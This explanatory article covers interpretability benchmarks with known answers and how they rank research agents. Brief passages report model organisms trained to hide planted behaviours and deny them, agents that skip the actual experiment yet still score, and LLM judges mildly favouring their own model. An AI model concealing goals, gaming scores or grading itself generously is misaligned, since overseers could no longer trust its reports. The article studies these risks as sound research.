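# Interpretability benchmarks with known answers as a way to rank and train research agents

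## What is a known-answer benchmark, and how could it select a research agent?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Engineers choose the training procedure, but an automatic process sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and nobody writes down the method the network ends up using. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability looks for an explanation in the network's internal steps rather than in its behaviour alone.

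Language models now do some interpretability research. An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another model, the subject model, and reports how that model works. A known-answer benchmark is a set of problems for such agents in which whoever built the subject model set the right answer in advance. Tan (2025), in the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called the field a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and agents can test most claims by intervening on the model. He also argued that agents can already run the experiments, and that the bottleneck is now reviewing their findings and knowing when to trust them.

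### The parts of a transformer, and how to test them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. It has two main kinds of component, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the other tokens, then takes a weighted average of information from them. An MLP layer processes each token's vector separately, transforming the information already there.

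*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example, a transformer that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One MLP layer marks each token as x or not x. One attention head then averages those marks over the positions up to the current one. These two components and the connection between them are the model's circuit for the task, meaning the subset of parts that carries it out. Finding which parts belong to a circuit is called circuit localization, and saying what each part does is called circuit explanation. A language model trained on ordinary text has far more parts, most of them irrelevant to any one task, and they aren't labeled.

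Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a component of a model matters. Suppose a model completes "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" with "Anna". We run it on a second prompt with the names swapped, so that the right completion is "Tom". Then we repeat the first run, but replace one component's output (its activation) with its value from the second run. If the model now answers "Tom", that component was carrying information that decides the answer. If the answer doesn't change, either the component is irrelevant here or another one compensates for it.

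Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time explains little. An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct the subject model's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing that a person or a language model can label.

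### One cycle of an agent's work

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) includes a full trace of an agent, HyVE, working on a transformer trained to do the same fraction-of-x task. HyVE receives the circuit's location and some example inputs and outputs, and has to work out what each component does. In this trace, HyVE runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and examines the first MLP layer.

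The agent first writes code to record the layer's output on four different tokens and compares the resulting vectors. The output for x is about 2.65 away from the outputs for the other tokens, which are only 0.04 to 0.07 away from each other. The agent hypothesises that the layer detects whether the current token is x and writes a yes-or-no signal into the residual stream. It tests this by activation patching, replacing the layer's output on an x with its output on a c, and the reverse. The normalised effects are about 0.97 and 0.99, close to a complete switch in both directions. The agent accepts the hypothesis and labels the layer an indicator, which matches the answer key.

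If the test had failed, the refuted guess would have gone back into the agent's instructions for another attempt, with a limit of three attempts per component. Other agents follow a similar loop. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one that writes three to five competing hypotheses in each round before choosing its next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

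### Why there is usually no answer key

The trace above can end with a check against the right label only because people built the model to contain that mechanism. An ordinary model has no such label. Lindner and colleagues write that because the programs transformers learn are unknown, it is unclear whether an interpretation succeeded.

An agent could also be tested on whether it reproduces published findings, but those findings may be wrong. Haklay and colleagues tried this with six published circuit analyses. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, a "previous-token" head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary text examples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejects the published label may be more accurate than the paper. Two explanations can also differ in level of detail and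 both be correct, and a language model may have seen the paper in training. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems, so it is not settled whether every question of this kind has one correct answer.

### Three ways to get a score anyway

Researchers can construct the subject model so that its circuit is known. Tracr compiles a human-readable program directly into a transformer's weights, and *InterpBench* (2024) supplies semi-synthetic transformers trained by gradient descent under a constraint that makes them follow a known circuit. The answer key then covers both which components matter and what each one does. However, these models are less realistic. Khan and colleagues, who built their benchmark on them, describe the circuits as smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many mechanisms in naturally trained models.

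One way to build a known-answer benchmark is to train a rule or habit into a real language model and have the agent discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56 such models, built from 14 behaviours that include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained not to confess. The agent submits ten guesses, and a separate language model judges whether any of them names the planted behaviour. The agent can use black-box tools, which work only through the subject model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, which read or change its activations or weights. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) plants a more exact rule in each of 720 models, a newly sampled small decision tree over ten labelled fields, and the agent has to predict the model's yes-or-no answers on new inputs.

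In both cases the key records what the model learned to do, but not how the weights do it. Zhong and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim their models store a decision tree as such. The subject model must also keep its general abilities. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a trait in order to study it, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that one that loses its general abilities while the trait is being planted no longer tells researchers much about capable, ordinarily trained models.

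*Standardise the task and score a proxy.* Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use ordinary pretrained models and fix everything else: the tasks, the prompts for patching and the metric. Nobody knows the true circuit, so they score faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the proposed circuit is left intact:

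$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the right answer over the answer to the patched-in prompt, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it patched, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. If the full model's margin is 4, the fully patched model's is 0 and the circuit's is 3, faithfulness is 0.75. This is not strictly a known-answer benchmark, and Mueller and colleagues note that if they had the true circuit, they could compute precision and recall instead. They added one model with a built-in circuit to the suite so that they could do this. But MIB has public leaderboards and a shared competition, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on, so people use its scores to choose between methods just as they would use scores based on known answers.

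### Four uses of a score

Suppose $S(a)$ is agent $a$'s benchmark score and $V(a)$ is how often the agent would be right on the research questions people care about. How closely $S$ has to follow $V$ depends on what people use the score for.

The least demanding use of a known-answer benchmark is to describe how an agent performed on it. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) reported that their best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions in *FIND*, a benchmark of small functions with known definitions. For this to be true, the answer key must be correct and the marking fair. The score need not follow $V$, as long as nobody reads it as a claim about anything other than those functions.

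Ranking several agents is harder. A flaw that lowers every agent's score equally now does no harm, but a flaw that favours one of them does, and the gaps between agents have to exceed the noise. The score also has to put partly wrong answers in the right order, because partly wrong answers are most of what agents produce. It can fail at this while recognising the right answer perfectly well. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size by faithfulness. On one InterpBench task the known circuit never scored below an alternative that reproduced the model's answers less well. Among the alternatives themselves, however, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.5% to 18.2% of pairs, depending on the kind of patching. (Worse here means matching fewer of the full model's answers on unseen prompts.)

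The next use of a benchmark is to search for a better agent design by generating many variants and keeping the one that scores highest. Zhong and colleagues set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve an interpretability agent on Pando, and it ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours. The highest score in such a search tends to overstate how good the winner is. If 78 variants were equally good, and each score carried an independent random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the apparent winner would on average look almost five points better than it was. Zhong and colleagues guarded against this by checking improvements on scenarios that the search had not used. Fresh test problems correct for luck, but they do not help if the score rewards the wrong thing, since a longer search then finds more of the wrong thing. Geng and colleagues similarly argue that better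 search for circuits helps only if the objective gives better circuits higher scores. The search will also produce designs that the benchmark's builders never considered, and $S$ has to follow $V$ for those too.

A similar problem has already occurred on a small scale. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their auditing tools using quick checks of whether each tool's output was informative, because full agent runs cost too much to repeat for every design decision. Some tools that did well when tested on their own did not help the agent find the planted behaviour.

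Using a benchmark's scores as training rewards demands the most of the benchmark. A search compares averages over many problems, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights in response to scores on individual attempts, strengthening whatever preceded a high score. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as an answer reached by experiment. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code some of their circuit problems without HyVE's fixed workflow, in a few cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the subject model. This matters little if the score only describes an agent, but using the score as a reward would teach the agent that it can skip loading the model. Training also requires many problems, because an agent trained on only a few may learn those particular problems. Mueller and colleagues already warn human researchers that working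 on the same few tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions".

### The hope and the doubt

The argument for going ahead anyway is that similar benchmarks helped language models improve. In *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an MIT CSAIL article on the laboratory's own work, Sarah Schwettmann, who co-led FIND, describes clean, simple benchmarks with ground-truth answers as "a major driver of more general capabilities in language models". She adds, "we hope that FIND can play a similar role in interpretability research." The FIND paper aims more modestly to characterise interpretability methods before anyone applies them to real-world models. Zhong and colleagues end their paper by inviting the community to improve scores on Pando.

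A benchmark score can be exact and still be a poor guide to how well an agent would handle real questions. A known answer removes uncertainty about whether a given explanation is correct, but it doesn't make a two-layer transformer that counts letters resemble a frontier model, or a planted habit resemble one that arose unplanned. Zhong and colleagues write that success on Pando does not guarantee success on harder tasks, but that failure is informative, because a method that struggles in an easy, controlled setting is unlikely to cope with a harder one. That seems right as a rule of thumb, and it would make known-answer benchmarks better for eliminating agents than for choosing among those that remain. However, a tool made for large, naturally trained models could do badly on a toy model for reasons peculiar to the toy.

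Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on built-to-order circuits, where its written explanations scored highest when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then tested it on a circuit that other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, for adding three numbers. Human raters judged one of Gemini's ten component descriptions correct, against six for GPT-5.4 and eight for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten components in one circuit is thin evidence, but someone choosing an agent by its benchmark score would most want to rule out a reversal of that size.

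## How is a transformer built so that its circuit is known?

Compiling a transformer and training one to follow a known circuit both start with a program for the task. The program must be written in a language that can express only what a transformer can compute.

### A language for what transformers can do

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced that language as RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2, ...). It can change each position's value separately, which corresponds to an MLP layer. To move information between positions, it must use two operations that together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares pairs of positions and marks which ones each position should read, and `aggregate` averages a sequence over the marked positions.

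The language has the same limits as a transformer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a program can't loop for a number of steps that depends on the input. Within those limits, Weiss and colleagues wrote programs that count tokens, sort them and check whether brackets balance. To sort distinct numbers, a program can find each number's place in the sorted order by counting how many numbers are smaller, then move it there.

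The task from the agent trace above, computing the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, takes three lines. Lindner and colleagues call the program frac_prevs and use it as their main example:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line writes a 1 wherever the token is x and a 0 elsewhere. The second marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the marked positions. On the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

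| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| positions marked by `prevs` | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues could determine from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it, but did not produce the weights. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that produces the weights in six steps.

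Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node per operation. In the frac_prevs program, `tokens` feeds `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` feed `frac_prevs`. It then lists the values each node could take, which it can do because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. With inputs of at most three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

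These lists determine how many dimensions each variable takes up in the residual stream. Tracr stores a categorical variable with one dimension per possible value, setting the dimension for the current value to 1 and the rest to 0. It stores a numerical variable as the value of a single dimension. The programmer specifies which kind each variable is, and `is_x` must be numerical here because the attention head will average it. The compiled frac_prevs model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input embeddings, which encode the token, its position and a constant that always equals 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Each variable keeps the same dimensions throughout the network and shares them with no other variable.

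Next, Tracr translates each node separately into a block of weights, using a library of hand-designed parts. An operation on a single position becomes an MLP. For `is_x`, the MLP reads the token dimensions and writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is x. A `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head, whose weights split into two matrices. $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head reads, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them and where it writes the result.

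The $W_{QK}$ matrix has to turn a yes-or-no selection into the weighted average that attention computes. Tracr starts from a matrix $\tilde W_{QK}$ that gives a selected pair of positions a score of 1 and any other pair a score of 0. It then adds a correction and scales up the result:

$$W_{QK} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\tilde W_{QK} + \beta\, x_{\text{one}}\, x_{\text{start}}^{\top}\right)$$

Here $x_{\text{one}}$ is the constant dimension and $x_{\text{start}}$ is the dimension for the marker Tracr puts at the start of every input. The correction gives the marker a score of $\beta$ from every position. Attention weights always sum to one, so a head must read something. With $\beta = 1/2$, it reads the marker only when it has selected nothing else. The factor $1/T$ is 100 by default. For the token c in "x a c x", the scaled scores are 100 for each of the first three tokens, 0 for the last one and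 50 for the marker. Softmax, which converts scores into weights, gives each of the three selected tokens almost exactly 1/3 and the marker about $6 \times 10^{-23}$. The head then averages 1, 0 and 0 from the `is_x` dimension and writes 1/3 into the `frac_prevs` dimension.

Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers. The head uses `is_x`, which the MLP computes, so it must come after the MLP, but Tracr's transformers always start with an attention layer. The compiled model therefore has an attention layer that does nothing, the MLP, the head, and a final MLP layer that also does nothing. Tracr joins these blocks into a full model, written in an intermediate language with labelled dimensions, and converts it into ordinary weight matrices. The result runs as a standard transformer, except that it lacks layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models include.

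The circuit is known because each step of the program can be traced to a part of the model, and Lindner and colleagues gave up some convenience in Tracr to preserve this. RASP lets a programmer combine two selections with "or", but a single attention head generally can't. If the head adds the two sets of scores, a position that meets both conditions scores 2 and one that meets a single condition scores 1, and the scaled softmax then sends almost all the attention to the first instead of treating them equally. A programmer can get around this by first building variables that hold pairs of values. Tracr doesn't do so automatically, because the extra MLPs would break the one-to-one match between selections in the program and heads in the model.

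### Why compiled weights are unlike trained ones

The layout that makes a compiled model easy to label also makes it unlike a trained one. As *InterpBench* describes them, Tracr models have mostly zero weights and activations. They also have no superposition, the overlapping storage of more features than there are dimensions. Lindner and colleagues note that each variable lines up with its own dimensions, so a person can often understand the model just by looking at its residual stream. An interpretability agent could do the same and get a perfect score without any skill that would help on a trained model.

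Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a loss that rewarded matching the original model's output and its activations at every layer. For frac_prevs, 6 dimensions worked about as well as the original 14. A compressed sorting model also got almost every answer right, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point the same way. The original stored each number's target position as a category, and the compressed model appeared to store it as a single quantity. Gradient descent under a fairly tight constraint had changed the mechanism in this case, and Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's labels were no longer an exact answer key for the compressed model.

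### More programs

Few researchers write RASP fluently, which limited how many compiled models existed. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) supplied 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer first asked GPT-4 to write every program. It got 49 right, and they wrote the rest by hand. To count as correct, a program had to run without errors, match a Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile into weights. The compiled transformer then had to give the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs.

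They also set 101 of the programs as a test for language models. The best result was 57 correct, by a version of GPT-4-turbo that had 20 examples in its prompt and up to five attempts at each program. The same model solved 96% of the tasks in Python. These are 2024 models, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the gap to shrink. More important for a benchmark is how simple most of the programs are. A typical one uses about six RASP functions, though the most complex uses 43. (Other groups have generated random RASP programs in bulk to train decompilers, networks that recover a program from weights.)

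Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend their models for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. The set is small, and a method tuned on such sparse weights may end up exploiting the sparsity. The same concern applies to searching over agent designs, or training an agent, using scores from these models.

### Training a network to follow a program

Training can produce a transformer with ordinary-looking weights whose circuit is still known. Weiss and colleagues took a step towards this by training transformers on three tasks with an extra loss term that pushed the attention patterns towards those of a RASP program. The transformers learned the patterns and scored above 99% on the tasks. But attention patterns are only part of a mechanism. Interchange intervention training (IIT), from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), constrains what the components'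 outputs do.

An interchange intervention is the same operation as activation patching. It runs a model $M$ on one input, the base $b$, but sets a variable $V$ to the value it has on another input, the source $s$. $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ is the resulting output. The method applies the same swap to the program and to the network, and trains the network until their outputs agree.

This first requires deciding which part of the network represents which variable of the program. *InterpBench* maps each MLP in the compiled Tracr model to the MLP in the same layer of a new, larger network, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head in that layer. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, while Tracr models usually have one or two, so some heads have no assigned role. In the model that HyVE examined, `is_x` is assigned to the MLP in layer 0 and `frac_prevs` to head 2 in layer 1.

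Suppose $H$ is the compiled model, $M$ is the network in training, $\Pi(V)$ is the part of $M$ that stands for variable $V$, and $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs. The IIT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(\text{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(M, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

For example, let the base be "x a c x" and the source "c x a a". On the source, `is_x` is 0, 1, 0, 0. Using those values when the program runs on the base changes its output from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The network must produce the same changed output when we replace its layer-0 MLP activations with those from the source.

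However, this loss includes no swaps on components that correspond to nothing in the program, and those components can affect the output. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$. One component computes $3x + 2$, two spare components compute $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. Because the spare components cancel out, every answer is right, and so is the result of every swap on the main component. But patching only one spare component changes the output. An agent that tested components one at a time would correctly report that the spare component matters, but this would count as an error under the answer key.

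Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which the InterpBench team introduced, adds a penalty for this. If $U$ is a component outside the circuit and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M, b, s, U)\big)$$

This term is zero only if replacing $U$'s activations with those from another input leaves the answer correct. A third term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_b \ell(y_b, M(b))$, trains the network to do the task correctly without any swaps. For its 16 main models, the team took a separate training step on each term, repeating until the network gave the expected output for every swap in a validation set, whether the swapped component was inside or outside the circuit. For 69 later models, it added the terms into one loss. It also swapped a random half of the spare components at once, so that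 one spare component couldn't compensate when another was patched.

The formulas don't fully determine what each component computes. In frac_prevs, replacing either `is_x` or `frac_prevs` with its source value gives the same final output, the source's own answer. The loss could therefore also be low if the MLP encoded which letter is present and the head picked out the x's. HyVE found that this MLP's outputs for the other letters were nearly identical, so the "indicator" label fits the model in that trace, but the loss alone does not ensure this. The constraint also applies only to whole heads. A head can do its job through what it attends to, what it copies, or both, and the answer key doesn't specify which.

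### How exact the key is, and how realistic the models are

InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 of which follow Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench. The remaining model follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for the name-completion task in the Anna and Tom example. It has six layers, four heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Training one model usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card.

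To check the answer key, the team patched each component in turn and counted how often the output changed. In networks trained with plain IIT, some components outside the circuit had large effects. With the strictness penalty, components outside the circuit almost never changed the output in any of the 16 main models. The worst case was frac_prevs, where one such component changed the output in about 9% of interventions, even though the team had given the penalty its largest weight there.

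The answer key holds up less well under other tests. When the team set single components to zero, many outside the circuit turned out to matter. When it replaced everything outside the frac_prevs circuit with average activations, none of the model's answers came within 0.05 of the original, the threshold for counting as correct. Allowing an error of 0.25, which is large for a fraction between 0 and 1, raised accuracy to about 84%. The classification models kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy under the same test. The InterpBench paper points out that removing many components at once pushes a network into states that did not occur in training, and that researchers already regard setting components to zero as unreliable. It also concedes that the circuits may not be "entirely true". So even with a known circuit, a score depends on whether the grader's test matches the kind of swap used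 in training.

To test realism, the team compared three networks that do the frac_prevs task: one compiled, one trained with SIIT and one trained in the ordinary way. It measured how far each model's weight distribution was from the ordinary model's using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The result was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. The team then ran ACDC, an automatic method that works backwards from the output and drops connections with little effect. It removed the connections ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured each model's remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary models' accuracy was 0.80 for the SIIT models and 0.57 for the compiled ones. Plain IIT scored slightly better on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), so SIIT's strict penalty may reduce realism a little, though the team considers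 the differences too small to support firm claims.

These results favor SIIT over Tracr, but the ordinary networks in the comparison were also tiny models trained on one toy task. The tests show that SIIT weights look like those gradient descent would find at that size, but they did not include a language model.

### What the models leave out

The first limitation is that these circuits are small. Khan and colleagues, who turned 84 of these models into a benchmark for agents, count 163 components in total, an average of 1.94 per circuit. Many of the tasks apply one function to every number in the input, such as squaring it or taking its cosine, which a single MLP can do.

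Each model also performs only one task. A language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks, and much of the difficulty of interpreting it is telling apart the jobs that a single component does. InterpBench does not test sparse autoencoders on its models because the models contain too few features for the result to mean much. It suggests training several circuits into each model as future work.

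The circuits are also cleaner than natural ones. In most of the 16 main models, patching any component of the circuit changed the answer every time. The InterpBench paper ran the same test on GPT-2 small, a naturally trained language model, using the published circuit for the name-completion task. Patching a component in that circuit changed the answer in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside. In GPT-2 small, many components may share the task and back each other up. The strict penalty removes this kind of redundancy, so InterpBench gives agents no practice with it.

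Some mechanisms are ones that nobody would write as a program. Weiss and colleagues do not expect any researcher to write a strong language model in RASP, since no programming language can express one. Even on tasks that people can program, training may find another method. Weiss and colleagues trained small transformers on eight tasks without specifying a method, and the attention patterns fully matched the RASP program on only one. On sorting, transformers with one layer did about as well as those with the two layers the program needed. They seemed to count how often each token appeared, which is enough to sort inputs drawn from a small alphabet. Finding surprises like this is much of the point of interpretability, but SIIT prevents them because it trains the network until it follows a method that a person wrote.

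Lindner and colleagues think future compilers could overcome many of Tracr's limits. RASP's selections are all-or-nothing, but an extended language could allow graded attention. It could perhaps also handle components that raise or lower the probability of a next word, which RASP can't express. Better compression could make the weights more efficient, and rotating the residual stream would stop anyone from reading variables directly from its dimensions.

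Lindner and colleagues describe two fundamental limits on using compiled models in place of real ones. Compiled models will always be simpler, and nobody is likely to compile a full language model. They will also tend to be easier to interpret and to fit researchers' existing ideas about transformers, since people with those ideas wrote the programs. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a minimum bar for an interpretability tool. The second limit seems more serious for choosing agents, because a larger compiler could produce bigger problems but still only mechanisms that someone had thought of.

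Lindner and colleagues also warn that a good method might fail on compiled models because it relies on features that only real models have. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue instead that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also work on Tracr ones, and the InterpBench paper likewise argues that a method which fails on its models will not give faithful results on the best language models. But InterpBench's own comparison of circuit-finding methods gives some support to the warning. ACDC, which intervenes on the network, clearly beat subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching, which rely on the network's gradients. Earlier tests on circuits that people had found by hand had not separated ACDC from subnetwork probing, so the known answers helped to rank them. But the team also found that the gradients in its models were very small, possibly because it had trained the models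 until they passed every swap. If so, the two gradient-based methods lost partly because of how the team made the test models, and the ranking might not hold on a network trained in the ordinary way.

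## How well do agents explain circuits built to order, and do the scores separate the agents?

FIND, the 2023 benchmark of functions with known definitions, tests a simpler skill than explaining a circuit. The agent runs a function on inputs it chooses and describes the function from the outputs. The more than 2,000 functions include numeric formulas, string operations such as reversing a word, and word-level functions that a language model is instructed to simulate, such as scoring how closely a word relates to road transport. Schwettmann and colleagues made some deliberately irregular. One maps countries to their capitals except for countries in Asia, and some formulas return random values on one interval.

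The benchmark scored answers in two ways. For numeric and string functions, the agent also wrote code, and the benchmark compared the code's output with the true function's. A numeric answer passed if its mean squared error was below a tenth of the function's own mean square, and a string answer had to match exactly on ten test inputs. For written descriptions, a second language model read the description and picked the example that fitted it from three, only one of which came from the true function. Guessing scores about 0.33 on this test, and an agent running on Llama-2 scored the same on string functions.

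The strongest agent, running on GPT-4, wrote correct code for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its written descriptions of string functions scored 0.82, because a vague or slightly wrong description can still be good enough for the three-way choice. The agent also missed local details. In one published transcript, the function drops steeply from 9.7 to 0.7 around an input of 5.7 and is flat on either side. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and its results showed the drop between 5 and 8, but it wrote that the drop came between −6 and 0. In the MIT CSAIL article, Tamar Rott Shaham, who co-led the work, attributes such misses to too little sampling in irregular regions, but in this case the agent had the right data and misread it.

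The gap between agents depended on whether they started with example inputs. On functions that respond to a single concept, GPT-4 scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 when each had to find its own inputs. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave both a starting list of examples, some of them related to the concept, the scores were 0.89 and 0.88.

### From functions to circuits

Khan and colleagues released AgenticInterpBench in June 2026, building it from 84 of the semi-synthetic transformers. The agent can inspect the inside of a transformer and experiment on its parts. For each of the 163 components, it must choose one of five role labels and write a sentence on what the component does. It must also describe the task that the whole circuit performs.

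The dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, gives the number of components with each label:

| Label | What the component does | Kind of component | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms each position's value separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of the token and writes a yes-or-no signal | MLP | 15 |
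| Aggregator | Reduces several positions to a count, fraction or total | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

Each label applies to only one kind of component, and the agent knows from a component's name whether it is an MLP or an attention head. An agent could label 104 of the 163 components correctly (64%) without running any experiments, by calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator. An accuracy of 0.75 is therefore less impressive than it would be if the five labels were equally common.

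Khan and colleagues derived the labels and reference sentences from the program each model follows and the map that *InterpBench* provides from program variables to trained components. This is sensible, but the labels and sentences describe the program more directly than the trained weights. One of their grading examples shows why this could matter. An agent wrote that the attention head in the fraction-of-x model attends preferentially to the x's. Khan and colleagues present this as partly correct, because the head should attend equally to all earlier positions. That is how the program works, but SIIT doesn't fix where a head attends, so someone would have to look at the trained head's attention to know whether the agent was wrong.

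### HyVE's loop

HyVE (short for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) works through a circuit one component at a time, and each stage has its own instructions:

1. In the observation stage, the agent plans what to record about the component, writes code to record it and summarises the result. The instructions forbid interventions at this point.
2. It proposes one hypothesis, which should specify what the component computes, which positions it works on and what it contributes to later layers. If earlier hypotheses failed, the agent must explain why and narrow the new one accordingly.
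3. It designs and runs an experiment that includes at least one intervention, such as activation patching, or mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average. The agent then decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, and the instructions tell it to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous.
4. Once it has been through all the components, it assigns the labels and writes the one-sentence descriptions.
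5. It describes how information flows through the circuit and what task the circuit performs, checking this against at least two of the example inputs and outputs.

HyVE's instructions for the last stage also tell the agent to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanisms. That's reasonable advice for getting the task right, but it means the task score partly measures how well a language model can guess a rule from a few examples.

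### Who marks the written answers

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the sentences about components as wrong, partly right or right, and the task descriptions as right or wrong. Khan and colleagues keep the lower of the two grades for each answer, so one generous judge can't raise a score alone. They rescale the component grades to a 0–1 range.

Two graduate students marked a sample of the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The judges agreed with the students nearly as well as the students agreed with each other. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 110 component descriptions, kappa was 0.80 between the two students and 0.75 between the lower of the students' marks and the lower of the judges' marks. On 62 task descriptions, the figures were 0.96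 and 0.86.

Agreement was much worse on whether an agent's experiment tests its hypothesis. The students agreed with each other at only 0.46, and at 0.37 on a smaller sample covering all the backbones (the language models that HyVE runs on). Khan and colleagues therefore left this measure out of the official scores. That is a reasonable scoring decision, but it means the official scores don't directly reward designing a good test.

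The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were also among the agents being scored. Each gave its own model's task descriptions a higher average than the other judge did (0.73 against 0.67 for GPT-5.4, and 0.90 against 0.85 for Gemini), while both gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.77. The effect is small and doesn't change the order of the agents on this metric, and keeping the lower of the two judges' scores limits it further.

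### Four backbones, several orders

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on three proprietary models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and on a smaller open one, Qwen-3-Coder-30B. They found no backbone that was best on everything:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions, marked by GPT-5.4 (0–1) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Component descriptions, marked by Gemini (0–1) | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
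| Task descriptions, marked by GPT-5.4 (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Task descriptions, marked by Gemini (0–1) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Hypotheses follow from observations, marked by a person (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Experiments test the hypothesis, marked by people (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code ran successfully (31 circuits, mean of three runs) | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
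| API cost of one full run | $77 | $148 | $34 | self-hosted |

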